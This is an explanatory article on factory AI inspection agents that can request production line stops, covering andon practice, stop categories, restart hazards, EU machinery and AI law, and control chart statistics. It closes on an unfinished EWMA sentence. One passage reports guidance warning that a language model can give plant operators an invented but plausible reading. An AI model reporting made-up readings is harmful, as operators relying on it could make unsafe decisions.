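# AI inspection agents that can stop a production line: when to trust them and how they fail

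## What the agent watches and what a line stop does

An inspection agent is software that takes over part of a factory's inspection work. It reads inspection and process data, judges whether the process has gone wrong and can start a response. The response may be only a message to a supervisor, but in some plants it is a line stop, a command that halts all or part of a production line for a quality reason. A line stop keeps the plant from making more bad product, but it can also interrupt good production, so an agent with this power can do damage by stopping a healthy line as well as by letting a faulty one run.

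### One oven on the line

Suppose a worker on an assembly line fits the wrong gasket to an oven. The conveyor carries the oven to an inspection station, where a sensor detects it and triggers a camera. A model trained on pictures of correct and incorrect ovens gives the new picture a score, say 0.97 for "wrong gasket". The score is above the limit that engineers chose beforehand, so the agent sends a stop request to the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the line's fixed control logic.

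The agent only requests a stop, and the PLC carries it out. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this kind of control in its guide to operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which computes a command from its algorithm and target values, and an actuator such as a motor, valve or switch executes the command. The agent's request is one more input to this loop. Someone must have written a rule for it into the PLC program, such as "on a quality stop request, halt conveyor section 4 and light the lamp", and the request will trigger only what that rule specifies. Anyone who wants to know what a stop will do has to read that program.

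A stop usually halts one section of the line. The sections before it keep running until the space between them fills up, and the sections after it until they run out of ovens. Each station in the halted section may hold a partly finished oven, perhaps with a screw half driven or a cable not yet plugged in. Somebody has to finish that step when the line restarts, but the interrupted worker may believe it is already done, so the stop can cause a new defect. The oven with the wrong gasket also stays on the conveyor until someone takes it off. Meanwhile, a lamp or loudspeaker signals for someone to come and find the cause.

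### A bad part and a bad process

The first picture of a wrong gasket looks the same whether the mistake happened once or will keep happening. A worker may have reached into the wrong bin once, in which case pulling that oven off for repair fixes the problem. Or someone may have loaded the station with a whole box of wrong gaskets, and every oven from now on will have the same fault. The second case is a production excursion, a period in which a process has left its normal state and is making, or is likely to make, bad product.

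A line stop keeps an excursion from producing more bad ovens, but it does nothing about those already built. For those, the plant can use a product hold, which sets suspect ovens aside so that they cannot ship while the line keeps running. An excursion can begin before any part is bad. If the pressure in a glue nozzle falls steadily towards its lower limit, every joint may still pass inspection for an hour. An inspection agent therefore needs process data such as pressures, temperatures and cycle times as well as pictures.

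The two errors that matter most for such an agent follow from the definition of an excursion. A false stop is a line stop when no excursion was under way. A missed excursion is an excursion during which the agent did not act. Both terms concern the process rather than the part, so an agent can judge parts correctly and still make either error. If a worker slips only once, stopping the line is a false stop even if the camera was right about the gasket. Software that correctly marks forty ovens in a row for repair has still missed the excursion if it never responds to the run of defects.

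### Jidoka and the andon signal

Stopping at a defect is much older than AI. Toyota calls the practice *jidoka*, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", and traces it to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota Group. His 1896 power loom had a device that stopped the machine when the weft thread broke. In a Toyota plant today, a machine that detects an abnormality can stop itself, and a worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line. Toyota says this keeps defective products from moving on to the next process and means nobody has to stand beside a machine just to watch it. Toyota also insists that people learn to do the job well by hand and to recognise abnormalities in it before they build the detection into a machine.

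The stop comes with a call for help. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*, a reference entry from a body that promotes Toyota's methods, describes the typical andon (Japanese for "lamp") as an overhead signboard with a number for each workstation or machine. A number lights up to call the team leader when a machine sensor detects a problem or a worker pulls the cord. The institute's *Team Leader* describes this person as an hourly worker who supports five to eight others and has no fixed production job, which leaves the leader free to respond.

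When a worker pulls the cord on Toyota's final-assembly lines, the line keeps moving to a fixed position, the end of each station's work cycle, while the team leader tries to solve the problem. The line stops there only if the leader hasn't solved it by then, when every station has just finished its step. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, a stop at an arbitrary point would interrupt every other operation and could lead workers to assemble something incorrectly. A reader's comment at Toyota UK Magazine quotes the website of Toyota's Kentucky plant, which describes the andon as an alert system more than a line stop. Toyota says that once work stops, it does not resume until someone has resolved the problem.

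A fixed-position stop lets a plant react to a single bad gasket without halting the line immediately. Nobody knows at first whether the gasket is a slip or a sign of a whole box of wrong parts, but a person has the rest of the cycle to find out. If it was a slip, the team leader has only had to walk over and check. If a plant routes an inspection agent's stop requests through the same mechanism, a person can catch a mistaken detection before it stops the line. The drawback is that the process keeps running for the rest of the cycle, which matters little for gaskets but a good deal for a machine that is ruining a part every second.

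### Stops for quality and stops for safety

Stopping a conveyor for a wrong gasket follows different rules from stopping it because somebody's sleeve is caught. The two stops look the same, and a plant that confuses them is dangerous.

A protective stop is part of a safety function, which is a control function that protects people or plant from harm. Engineers build and certify safety functions separately from quality control. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a person breaks a light beam in front of a press. An emergency stop, by contrast, must be initiated by a single human action, according to the 2006 edition of ISO's emergency-stop standard, which a 2015 edition has since replaced. The 2006 edition also defines the emergency stop device as manually actuated (ISO, 2006), so an inspection agent cannot make an emergency stop under that definition.

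Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants often have a separate safety system. NIST describes it as having its own sensors, logic and actuators, which bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. Engineers often keep this system independent of ordinary control so that a control failure does not disable it. In a safe state the hazard is under control, but some equipment may still need to run. For example, a reactor that needs cooling is safer with its pumps running.

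The safety functions must work in full whether the inspection agent is running, broken or switched off. A quality stop does not make it safe to reach into the machine, because the software that halted the conveyor may restart it. The firmest official position on using AI for safety decisions comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US cybersecurity agency and partners that include agencies of six other countries. It says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

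### Where the agent sits in the plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's computers into layers, which run from the physical equipment at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. The first two columns of the table follow CISA, and the third applies the layers to the oven.

| Level | What sits there | Part in the oven's line stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The camera and the conveyor motor |
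| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Receives the request and halts the section |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems and operator screens | Displays the alarm to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, which track production, and historians, which store past process data | Supplies the history of the oven and of the gasket lot |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | None is needed for the stop |

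The supervisory system at level 2 oversees a line or cell, while the PLC at level 1 runs it from moment to moment. According to NIST, a PLC can be the primary controller in smaller installations, such as automobile assembly lines, generally with no central control server and minimal human involvement.

An inspection agent has no fixed place in this scheme. Models that classify or predict typically run somewhere in levels 0 to 3, and CISA reports that some modern PLCs can run small pre-trained ones. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. CISA prefers that the plant push data out without giving the AI system standing access back in. A stop command from those levels would have to travel into the plant, so a plant that wants a language-model agent to stop a line must either run the agent close to the equipment or open a path for the command.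 The narrower the path, the less other traffic can get through. CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, but an appliance factory has the same layers and the same problem.

### Two designs

The simpler kind of inspection agent is a trained detector with a fixed stop rule. The detector scores each picture or set of readings, and the rule halts the section when the scores meet a set condition, for example when three of the last five ovens score above the limit. Engineers can replay old pictures through the system and count how often it would have stopped the line. Its weakness is that it uses only the inputs its builders gave it. If the gasket supplier changes the colour of a good gasket, the scores may rise, and the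 system cannot check the delivery note.

A language-model agent can check the delivery note. After an alert, it might look up whether a new lot of gaskets went to the station that morning, ask for a second picture and search the maintenance log. It then chooses among the responses its builders allow, which could include calling the team leader, holding the last twenty ovens or requesting a stop. The chip maker NVIDIA describes an alarm-handling assistant with the typical parts: a prompt that states the goal and carries a batch of alarms, language models that reason, and tools that connect them to other systems. A smaller model handles simple coordination, and a larger one handles the harder reasoning.

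This flexibility makes the agent harder to predict. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different responses. The agent might stop the line for one excursion and phone someone about an identical one. It is also slow for machine control. NVIDIA's assistant is meant to respond within seconds, whereas the control loops that NIST describes have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A response within seconds is fast enough to stop the line at the end of a work cycle, but too slow if the line must halt before the next stroke of a press. The two designs combine easily, with a fast detector raising the alert and a language model investigating it.

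### Two current cases

The first design, or something close to it, is already in use at GE Appliances' Roper plant in LaFayette, in rural Georgia. NPR's September 2026 report *'It can outthink me'* describes AI-powered cameras and sensors throughout the plant. If a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music. "If you hear AC/DC, you know to come running down here," the plant's director of manufacturing operations told NPR. The music is a form of andon, but NPR describes the shutdown as coming with the detection and mentions no grace period in which someone could first clear the alarm.

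The company lets AI stop the line only for particular detections. When its data show a motor running hot, AI flags the motor and the plant schedules a repair, which avoids an unplanned halt that would cost $300 to $500 a minute. The company claims savings of $1.5 million to $2 million a year for each percentage point of improvement, but that figure refers to its manufacturing performance as a whole. NPR does not report how many of the camera's stops were false or how many excursions the cameras missed, so while the case is good evidence that a large manufacturer lets a camera halt production, it provides very little evidence about how often the camera is right.

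The second case is the Factory Operations Blueprint, a plan for others to build from, which NVIDIA (2026) describes in a technical post from November. A "factory manager" agent based on a language model coordinates several specialist agents. In the worked example, on a line that mounts components on circuit boards, an automated optical inspection raises an alert and a visual inspection agent examines the board again. Another agent sends a robot to carry the board to rework, and a third analyses process data over time and writes a report with the evidence and a recommended correction. These steps deal with one board and end with a recommendation. Developers define which decisions require an operator's review, so whoever builds the system decides whether an agent may halt the line on its own. The whole system can run inside the factory's own network, which shortens the path from the agent to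 the PLC.

The blueprint is a vendor's reference design, not evidence of performance. When NVIDIA announced it in June 2026, it named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy agents built on it. Most of the benefits NVIDIA listed for them were forecasts. Foxconn, for instance, "projects" an 80 percent improvement in the time it takes to find root causes. NVIDIA also said that an agent the software company Spingence is developing for the hardware maker Cooler Master has 99.6 percent defect recall, meaning that it catches that share of the real defects. The announcement does not include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged every part would have 100 percent recall.

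## Choosing which stops the agent may command

An agent that can halt a line can usually take milder actions too, such as sending an alert or setting one part aside. Its designer has to decide which of these actions it may take on its own for each section of the line and each state of the process. A conveyor of half-built ovens can usually stand for an hour with no harm except lost output, while a chemical reactor that has lost its cooling can become dangerous within ten minutes, so the two need different lists of permitted stops.

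### Six responses in order of force

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing by itself, but it brings someone to look | A few minutes of a person's attention | Dismiss it |
| Reject one part | That part moving on to the next station | One part, plus repair or re-inspection | Put the part back after a second look |
| Product hold | Suspect parts shipping, including earlier ones | Storage space, re-inspection, late deliveries | Release the parts |
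| Slow down | Some of the bad parts that full speed would produce | Lost output, and quality where the process depends on speed | Raise the speed and let the process settle |
| Stop at the end of the cycle | All bad parts after the current cycle | Lost output in the section and soon in its neighbours | Restart, with every station at a finished step |
| Stop at once | Further damage within the current cycle | The same lost output, plus half-finished work | Finish or remove each interrupted part, then restart |

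The responses are ordered by how much of the plant each one disturbs, but that order doesn't suit every process. If the agent slows a conveyor that carries painted panels through a drying oven, the panels bake for too long and good parts are ruined, so the designer of that line should leave the slow-down off the list. A mistaken rejection is easy to undo if the reject chute leads to a table, but impossible to undo if it leads to a shredder.

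Product hold is the only one of the six responses that covers parts made before the detection. Suppose the line builds one oven a minute, the agent detects a wrong gasket at 10:40, and the last oven that someone confirmed as correct left the station at 10:05. About 35 ovens are suspect, so every stop request should include a hold. A hold and an alert can often replace the stop for a while. If the plant has room to set aside another 60 ovens, people have an hour to find the cause before the line must stop.

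A sensible rule is to permit the mildest response that ends the damage in time. Fitting the wrong gasket to more ovens adds repair work, but a plant can usually accept that and let the line finish the cycle. A press with a cracked die scraps a part at every stroke and may destroy the die, which is a reason to permit an immediate stop. A separate calculation, needed only for the permitted responses, determines how strong a detection must be to justify the cost of each one.

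### Processes that standstill can harm

On an assembly conveyor, standing still mostly costs output. In other processes the movement itself keeps conditions under control.

In a furnace with a roller conveyor, the travel speed limits how much heat each part absorbs. If the rollers halt, the parts in the hottest zone overheat, and the rollers may sag under their own weight. A better stop closes the entrance, lets the load run out and keeps the rollers turning. On a line that carries molten metal or plastic, material that stops flowing can harden in a channel or nozzle, and somebody may have to cut it out before the line can restart. The stop sequence there has to drain or divert the material and leave the heaters on.

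A reactor that generates heat leaves even less time. Suppose its contents release 50 watts per kilogram, warming one kilogram by one degree takes 2,000 joules, and cooling holds the temperature steady. If the stop command also switches off the cooling pump, the temperature rises by 50/2,000 = 0.025 degrees a second, or 1.5 degrees a minute, and a safety margin of 40 degrees lasts about 27 minutes. But most reactions speed up as they warm, and if the heat release doubles with every 10 degrees, a common rule of thumb, the margin lasts only about nine minutes. The safe state for this reactor may be a closed feed valve with the stirrer and the cooling still running.

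Equipment can also become dangerous long after a stop. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes a distillation column at First Chemical in Mississippi that had been idle for five weeks in 2002 and still held 1,200 gallons of a raw material for dyes. Staff believed they had isolated the column, but steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the material until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. The CSB advises plants to keep monitoring pressure and temperature in standby equipment, and to define in advance when operators must empty it.

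Diverting material can be hazardous too. At a BP Amoco plant in Georgia in 2001, workers trying to start a production unit had mechanical trouble downstream and sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic to a catch tank, the plant's equivalent of a reject chute on an oven line. The plastic gave off gas, foamed up and plugged the vent. When workers began to open the tank twelve hours after the attempted start, the pressure blew off the cover and killed three of them. The CSB found that the company had analysed its hazards inadequately.

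The third accident in the CSB's digest is the most relevant to inspection agents because it followed a change to the control system. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after a long outage in which it had upgraded the controls. A runaway reaction burst a vessel and killed two people. The CSB found that the company had not applied its standard pre-startup safety review to the new control system, tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, or adequately trained the operators on the new controls.

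It is less clear how much more dangerous a restart is than steady running. The CSB repeats a figure from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 handbook that cites loss data published in 1992. In an earlier bulletin, the CSB reported that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 happened during startups of continuous equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170 (CSB 2005). These plants spend only a small part of their working life starting up, so even three in 38 is consistent with a higher risk, though it doesn't show how much higher. All of this evidence comes from chemical plants and refineries, so it is a poor guide to the risk of restarting a conveyor.

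*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several reasons why risk rises during startup: instructions are often inexact, valves may be in the wrong position, operators may be out of practice and tired after a long shutdown, and there is strong pressure to restart quickly. If a process plant normally restarts four times a year and a new agent adds one false stop a week, the plant will restart 56 times a year, fourteen times as often. Where restarts are hazardous, the added risk may be a bigger objection to an agent that stops the line too readily than the lost output.

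### Analysing a stop and a restart

In *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, Clarke (2022) notes that the hazard analysis engineers usually do before building a process often concentrates on steady running. Yet startup was by far the most common initiator in the losses he examined. Each stop on the agent's list therefore needs its own analysis, covering both the halt and the restart. The table shows the main questions for an oven conveyor and a roller furnace.

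| Question | Oven conveyor | Roller furnace |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on moving, heating or reacting? | Neighbouring sections | Burners and hot parts |
| What energy stays in the equipment? | Compressed air in tools, ovens on lifts | Heat in the walls, fuel gas in the pipes |
| How long can the process stand? | Hours, or minutes if a glue joint is open | Minutes, if the rollers halt under a load |
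| What can go wrong at restart? | A half-driven screw, a hand in the machine | Parts at the wrong temperature, unburnt gas |
| Which stop may the agent request? | Stop at the end of the cycle | Close the entrance and run the load out |

The answers depend on when the stop arrives, so the engineer goes through them for each step of the work cycle. For example, a stop while a lift is holding an oven in the air differs from one after the lift has set it down. The analysis should also cover a second stop shortly after a restart, when buffers are already full and the process has not settled. If the process can stay stopped for only a limited time, the PLC needs a timer that calls someone before the time runs out, and that person needs a procedure to follow.

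The CSB recommends written procedures for restarting after an emergency shutdown, detailed enough to prevent valves from being left in the wrong position. A factory can do the same on a smaller scale. For the oven conveyor, the restart card might list three steps: finish or remove every part the stop interrupted, check that nobody is inside the guards, and inspect the first oven by hand.

### What happens to the power

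A stop command can cut a motor's power immediately or bring the motor to rest first. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a support page from the drive manufacturer Lenze, explains what the motor does in each.

- In category 0, the control cuts the power immediately, and the motor coasts down or a brake stops it.
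- In category 1, the motor slows down under control, and the power goes off once it is at rest.
- In category 2, the motor slows down under control and stays powered, while the drive monitors that it remains in position.

Nothing steers a machine as it coasts during a category 0 stop, so this category is not always the safest choice. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its drives, warns users to keep out of the zone of operation until the axis has come to rest. For a quality stop, a controlled slowdown is usually better because the parts stay in position. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a category 2 stop also keeps the company's robots on their programmed path, which helps when an arm has to finish laying a bead of glue later.

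The drawback of category 2 is that the motors can still move. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in the event of danger, but not category 2. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), permits a stop that leaves the power on for operational reasons, but requires the control system to monitor and maintain the standstill.

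The stop category describes how a machine stops, not how reliably it does so. An ordinary PLC and a certified safety controller can both carry out a category 1 stop, but a person's safety may depend only on the safety controller's stop. The drive maker Kollmorgen advises engineers to choose the category by evaluating the machine's risks, and to give stop functions priority over start functions.

### Safety functions that work without the agent

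Engineers build safety functions to standards such as ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. Both grade a function by how often it may fail dangerously. Performance level d in ISO 13849, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low by watching an image model for a few months, and retraining the model would invalidate much of the evidence.

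The safety functions must work fully without the agent. The agent may add its own stops to the plant's existing ones, but it must never block, delay or reset a safety stop. Under the Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. For example, if the agent has requested a stop at the end of the cycle, eight seconds away, and a worker breaks a light beam after three seconds, the safety function must halt the conveyor then, without waiting for the cycle to end.

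Designers can break this rule without noticing. A single reset button may clear the quality stop and the safety stop together, so that someone who dismisses a false alarm about a gasket also clears a stop that was protecting a colleague. A quality sequence may hold closed a gate that the safety function needs to open. The agent's images may delay safety signals on a shared network. Engineers can check for these faults by running the plant's safety tests three times: with the agent working, switched off, and sending requests as fast as it can. The safety functions should react in the same way and within their specified time in every run.

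The US National Security Agency and its partners released joint guidance on 3 December 2025 that supports this separation (NSA, 2025). The guidance, led by CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), warns against using language models for safety decisions because they can be unreliable. A model can give plant operators an invented reading that looks plausible. Language models are the guidance's example of unsuitable AI, but it also warns that AI systems in general may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

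For AI control of non-safety functions, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution but forbid nothing. Where AI changes the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to bring in a person. They also call for failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual operation, and for performance limits below which the plant stops using the AI. They say operators should add the new ways the system can fail to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary and based on judgement rather than test results, so an appliance maker cannot use it to estimate how often an agent will fail, but its advice on fallbacks costs little to follow on an ordinary production line.

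### From request to restart

A sound command path leaves the agent with the judgement and gives every physical step to the PLC or a person.

1. The agent sends a request that names the section, the response it wants, the reason, the part number and the time of the picture.
2. The PLC checks the permitted conditions. The request must be recent, the section must be in automatic operation, the work cycle must have reached a step at which a stop is allowed, and the agent must not have used up its stops.
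3. If the checks pass, the PLC runs a fixed stop sequence that engineers have written and tested. If a check fails, it refuses the stop, records why, places the product hold and calls someone.
4. The stop latches, which means that the section stays stopped even if the agent withdraws its request or crashes.
5. A person finds the cause, deals with the interrupted parts, clears the latch and then gives a separate start command.

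The fixed sequence matters most when the agent contains a language model. The model may reason badly or give different answers to the same case, but it can only choose from a few stops whose hazards engineers have already analysed, and it cannot change the order in which valves close. The check on the request's age also matters for these agents, because a model that takes twenty seconds to decide may send the PLC a stop request for a part that has already left the section.

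The Machinery Regulation requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after any stoppage, but it allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without one if this creates no hazardous situation. Requiring a person to restart the line whenever the agent stops it is stricter than the law in those cases, but worthwhile because an agent that stopped the line because of dirt on the lens could restart it because of the same dirt. The person at the line can also see the half-finished work, which the camera may not show.

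Limiting the number of stops caps the damage from a faulty agent. Suppose a plant allows three stops per eight-hour shift and each takes 12 minutes to clear. The agent can then halt the line for at most 36 minutes, or 7.5 percent of the shift. At $500 a minute, the upper figure NPR reports for an unplanned halt at the Roper plant, that would cost $18,000. Without a limit, the same fault could keep the line down until somebody disconnects the agent.

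When the agent reaches its limit, the PLC should refuse only its stop requests and keep accepting its alerts and holds. A fourth stop request may well be genuine, because a real fault often comes back after a hasty restart, so the PLC should respond by calling a supervisor who can stop the line by hand. Only a named person should be allowed to raise the limit. The PLC should also report every refusal, because anyone who can provoke false stops could use up the limit on purpose. The limit applies only to the agent and must never count or restrict safety stops.

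### When the agent goes silent

An agent that sends no requests may have found no defects, or it may have crashed. To tell which, engineers usually have the agent send a regular heartbeat signal and program the PLC to raise an alarm when the signal is late. A heartbeat shows only that some part of the software is running. If the camera has frozen, the agent may keep judging the same image of a good part. As a stronger check, the PLC can count the parts that pass a simple sensor and compare that count with the number of judgements the agent has made from new images. If 50 ovens have passed and the agent has judged only 31, something is wrong even if the heartbeat is regular.

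The plant must decide beforehand what the PLC does when the agent's judgements stop arriving. If the PLC stops the line, every network fault becomes a line stop, and in a furnace or a reactor the stop may do more harm than the missing inspection. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for AI systems that fail without disrupting critical operations. For most quality inspections, the better default is to keep the line running, hold every part made since the last confirmed judgement and send a person to inspect by hand.

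That default fails if no later inspection can find the defect, or if the space for held parts runs out. For example, if a brake-parts maker relies on a camera to inspect the inside of a joint before the next station closes it, the maker cannot make up a missed inspection later. At such a station, the PLC should stop the section at the end of the cycle once the agent has sent no signal for a set time. This stop should not count against the agent's limit, because the PLC makes it under a fixed rule. When the agent comes back, a person should check that it correctly classifies a known good part and a known bad one before restoring its authority.

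### When EU law treats the agent as a safety component

Two European laws define "safety component" differently. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, it is a physical or digital component, including software, that is meant to fulfil a safety function and is placed on the market separately. A component qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could work without it or with a normal component in its place. An agent that only looks for wrong gaskets has no safety function, so it falls outside this definition.

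The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the AI Act's definition of a safety component more precise this summer. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The definition now excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety purposes, including quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

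On the oven line, a camera that stops the conveyor for a wrong gasket is fairly clearly doing quality control, since its failure would mean bad ovens or lost minutes. If the plant also relies on that camera to stop the conveyor when a worker climbs onto it, the camera has a safety purpose. An agent that performs only quality control but can halt a reactor that needs to keep moving is harder to classify. If a mistaken stop could injure someone, the agent probably counts as a safety component under the second paragraph, whatever its maker calls it. A PLC that blocks every dangerous request, backed by an independent safety system, would support the opposite conclusion, because the agent's failure alone would then endanger nobody. The text of the law does not settle whether such safeguards change the classification.

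The AI Act classes a safety component as "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties, only if the product it belongs to must also be assessed by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation prescribes special assessment procedures for certain categories of machinery, including machinery with certain AI-based safety functions.

The Omnibus also changed which law sets the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines. It moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French occupational-risk body, says that this reorganises the duties and that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation exist,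 manufacturers may use the corresponding AI Act standards to show that they comply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the uses listed in its Annex III, a list separate from product safety |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply, and the new requirements for machinery must apply by then |

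CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) urged the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions, partly because the standards for them would be late. The Omnibus amended the regulation in July but did not move the January 2027 date.

A plant that adds an agent to an existing machine also needs to check whether the addition is a "substantial modification" under the regulation. This is a physical or software change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that makes it necessary to alter the existing safety controls. An agent that can only request stops the machine already performs safely should fall outside this definition, but one that introduces a new way of stopping may fall within it. Official guidance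 on such borderline cases was not yet available in April 2026, when the Commission's machinery expert group, MEG (2026), recorded in its draft minutes that a guide to the regulation, including a part on AI, was in preparation.

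## Setting the criteria that detect an excursion

Before an inspection agent can request a stop, it needs a rule that separates an excursion from ordinary variation. The pressure in a glue nozzle wavers a little even when nothing is wrong, and the gasket camera gives slightly different scores to two correct ovens. Factories make this distinction with control charts, a method Walter Shewhart devised for an AT&T plant in 1924, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025). Even if an agent never draws the chart, the same arithmetic determines how often it raises a false signal and how long it takes to notice a real fault.

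### The parts of a control chart

A control chart plots a process measurement over time and has limits outside which a value is treated as unusual. According to SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*, each point summarises one sample, and the central line marks the expected value when the process is normal. The upper and lower control limits usually lie three standard errors from that line. A standard error measures how much a sample's summary typically varies by chance.

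SQC Online's *About Control Charts* gives an example with a target weight of 100 grams, a standard deviation of 5 grams and samples of ten. Averaging ten measurements reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √10, so the standard error is 5/√10 = 1.58 grams. The limits are three standard errors either side of the target, at 100 ± 4.74, or about 95.3 and 104.7 grams.

These limits describe what the process normally does, which may differ from what the customer accepts. If the customer accepts anything from 85 to 115 grams, the chart can signal while every pack is still good, which gives a useful early warning. But if the process normally varies more than the customer allows, the line can make bad packs all day without a signal. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the usual minimum for setting up a chart. The plant has to collect them while the process is running properly,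 because any fault present at the time will be counted as normal variation when the limits are set.

If the sample averages are independent and normally distributed, each point from a healthy process has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside three-sigma limits, where sigma is the standard deviation of whatever the chart plots. That is about one false signal every 370 decisions. The mean number of decisions until the chart signals is called its average run length. If each independent decision has signal probability α, the average run length is 1/α.

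The number of decisions before a false signal varies widely around the average. The chance of getting through 100 decisions without one is 0.9973 to the power of 100, or 76 percent, so about one healthy chart in four signals within its first 100 decisions. Half of all healthy charts signal within 257. An engineer who sees a false signal on the first morning hasn't necessarily set the limits wrongly.

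Three-sigma limits give one false signal in about 370 decisions on average. On a line that builds one oven a minute, with a decision for each oven, that is 1.3 false signals per eight-hour shift, which may be acceptable for an alert but is too many for a line stop. To get one false signal in 20 shifts, or 9,600 decisions, the engineer needs a probability of about 0.0001 per decision and limits at 3.9 sigma. Three sigma is a convention, and SQC Online notes that British practice uses 3.09. It makes more sense to decide first how many false signals a month are tolerable and then calculate the limits from that number.

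Sources disagree about what should follow a signal. Maghsoodloo, in university course notes, requires the process to stop while someone looks for a cause, and warns that false alarms are very expensive. Chang and Ghafariasl treat the chart only as a way to inform operators, who decide what to do. The second view suits an inspection agent better because it allows milder responses than a stop. The average run length also doesn't measure how likely a particular signal is to be real, which depends on how rare excursions are.

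### Detecting smaller shifts

Three-sigma limits detect large faults quickly and small ones slowly. If the mean moves by three sigma, half of the points cross the limit and the chart signals after two decisions on average. If the mean moves by one sigma, 2.3 percent of the points cross it, and the average wait is 44 decisions. NCSS's *X bar and R Charts* adds that the chart is poor at finding gradual trends, such as the clogging of a glue nozzle.

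Run rules look at several points together. Chang and Ghafariasl list the Western Electric rules of 1958, which signal in any of these cases:

- one point lies outside the three-sigma limits
- two of three consecutive points lie beyond two sigma
- four of five consecutive points lie beyond one sigma
- eight consecutive points lie on the same side of the central line

The eight-point rule, like similar rules, detects small shifts sooner but gives more false signals. In a healthy process, each point is equally likely to fall on either side of the center line, so eight in a row fall on the same side by chance after 255 points on average. Adding this rule to the three-sigma limits produces a false signal about every 150 points instead of every 370. After a one-sigma shift, 84 percent of points fall on the same side, and the eight-point rule alone signals after about 19 points, compared with 44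 for the three-sigma limits alone. Each further rule adds false signals, so an engineer who switches on all the rules in a software package should recalculate the average run length.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same evidence more efficiently. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* first expresses each reading as a number y of standard deviations from the normal mean. The chart then updates a running sum:

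C(new) = max[0, C(old) + y − k]

A second sum does the same for downward shifts, and the chart signals when either sum exceeds a limit h. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, each reading from a normal process lowers the upward sum by 0.5 on average, which keeps it near zero. After an upward shift of one sigma, each reading adds about 0.5, and the sum reaches 5 after roughly ten readings.

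The constant k should be half the size of the shift that the plant most wants to catch. According to the university slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), no other chart with the same average run length in normal operation then detects that shift sooner on average. Figures from JMP, a statistics software maker, compare the two charts.

| Shift in the mean, in sigma | Average decisions to a signal: three-sigma limits | Average decisions to a signal: CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
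|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal process) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts several times faster than three-sigma limits and gives fewer false signals. Three-sigma limits are faster only for large shifts, and then by less than one decision. That difference can still matter on a press that ruins a part at every stroke, so a plant may want both charts. Together they can give as many as one false signal in about 206 decisions, but widening the three-sigma limits to 3.5 sigma restores an average of about 380 decisions between false signals.

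A CUSUM adds up deviations over time, so somebody must reset it after a repair, or the deviations from before the repair will stop the line again. The ISO standard for these charts, which iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarises, includes a "fast initial response" version that starts the sum partway to the limit, so that the chart signals sooner after the restart if the repair missed a fault.

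The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is another chart with a memory. It mixes each new reading with the previous average:

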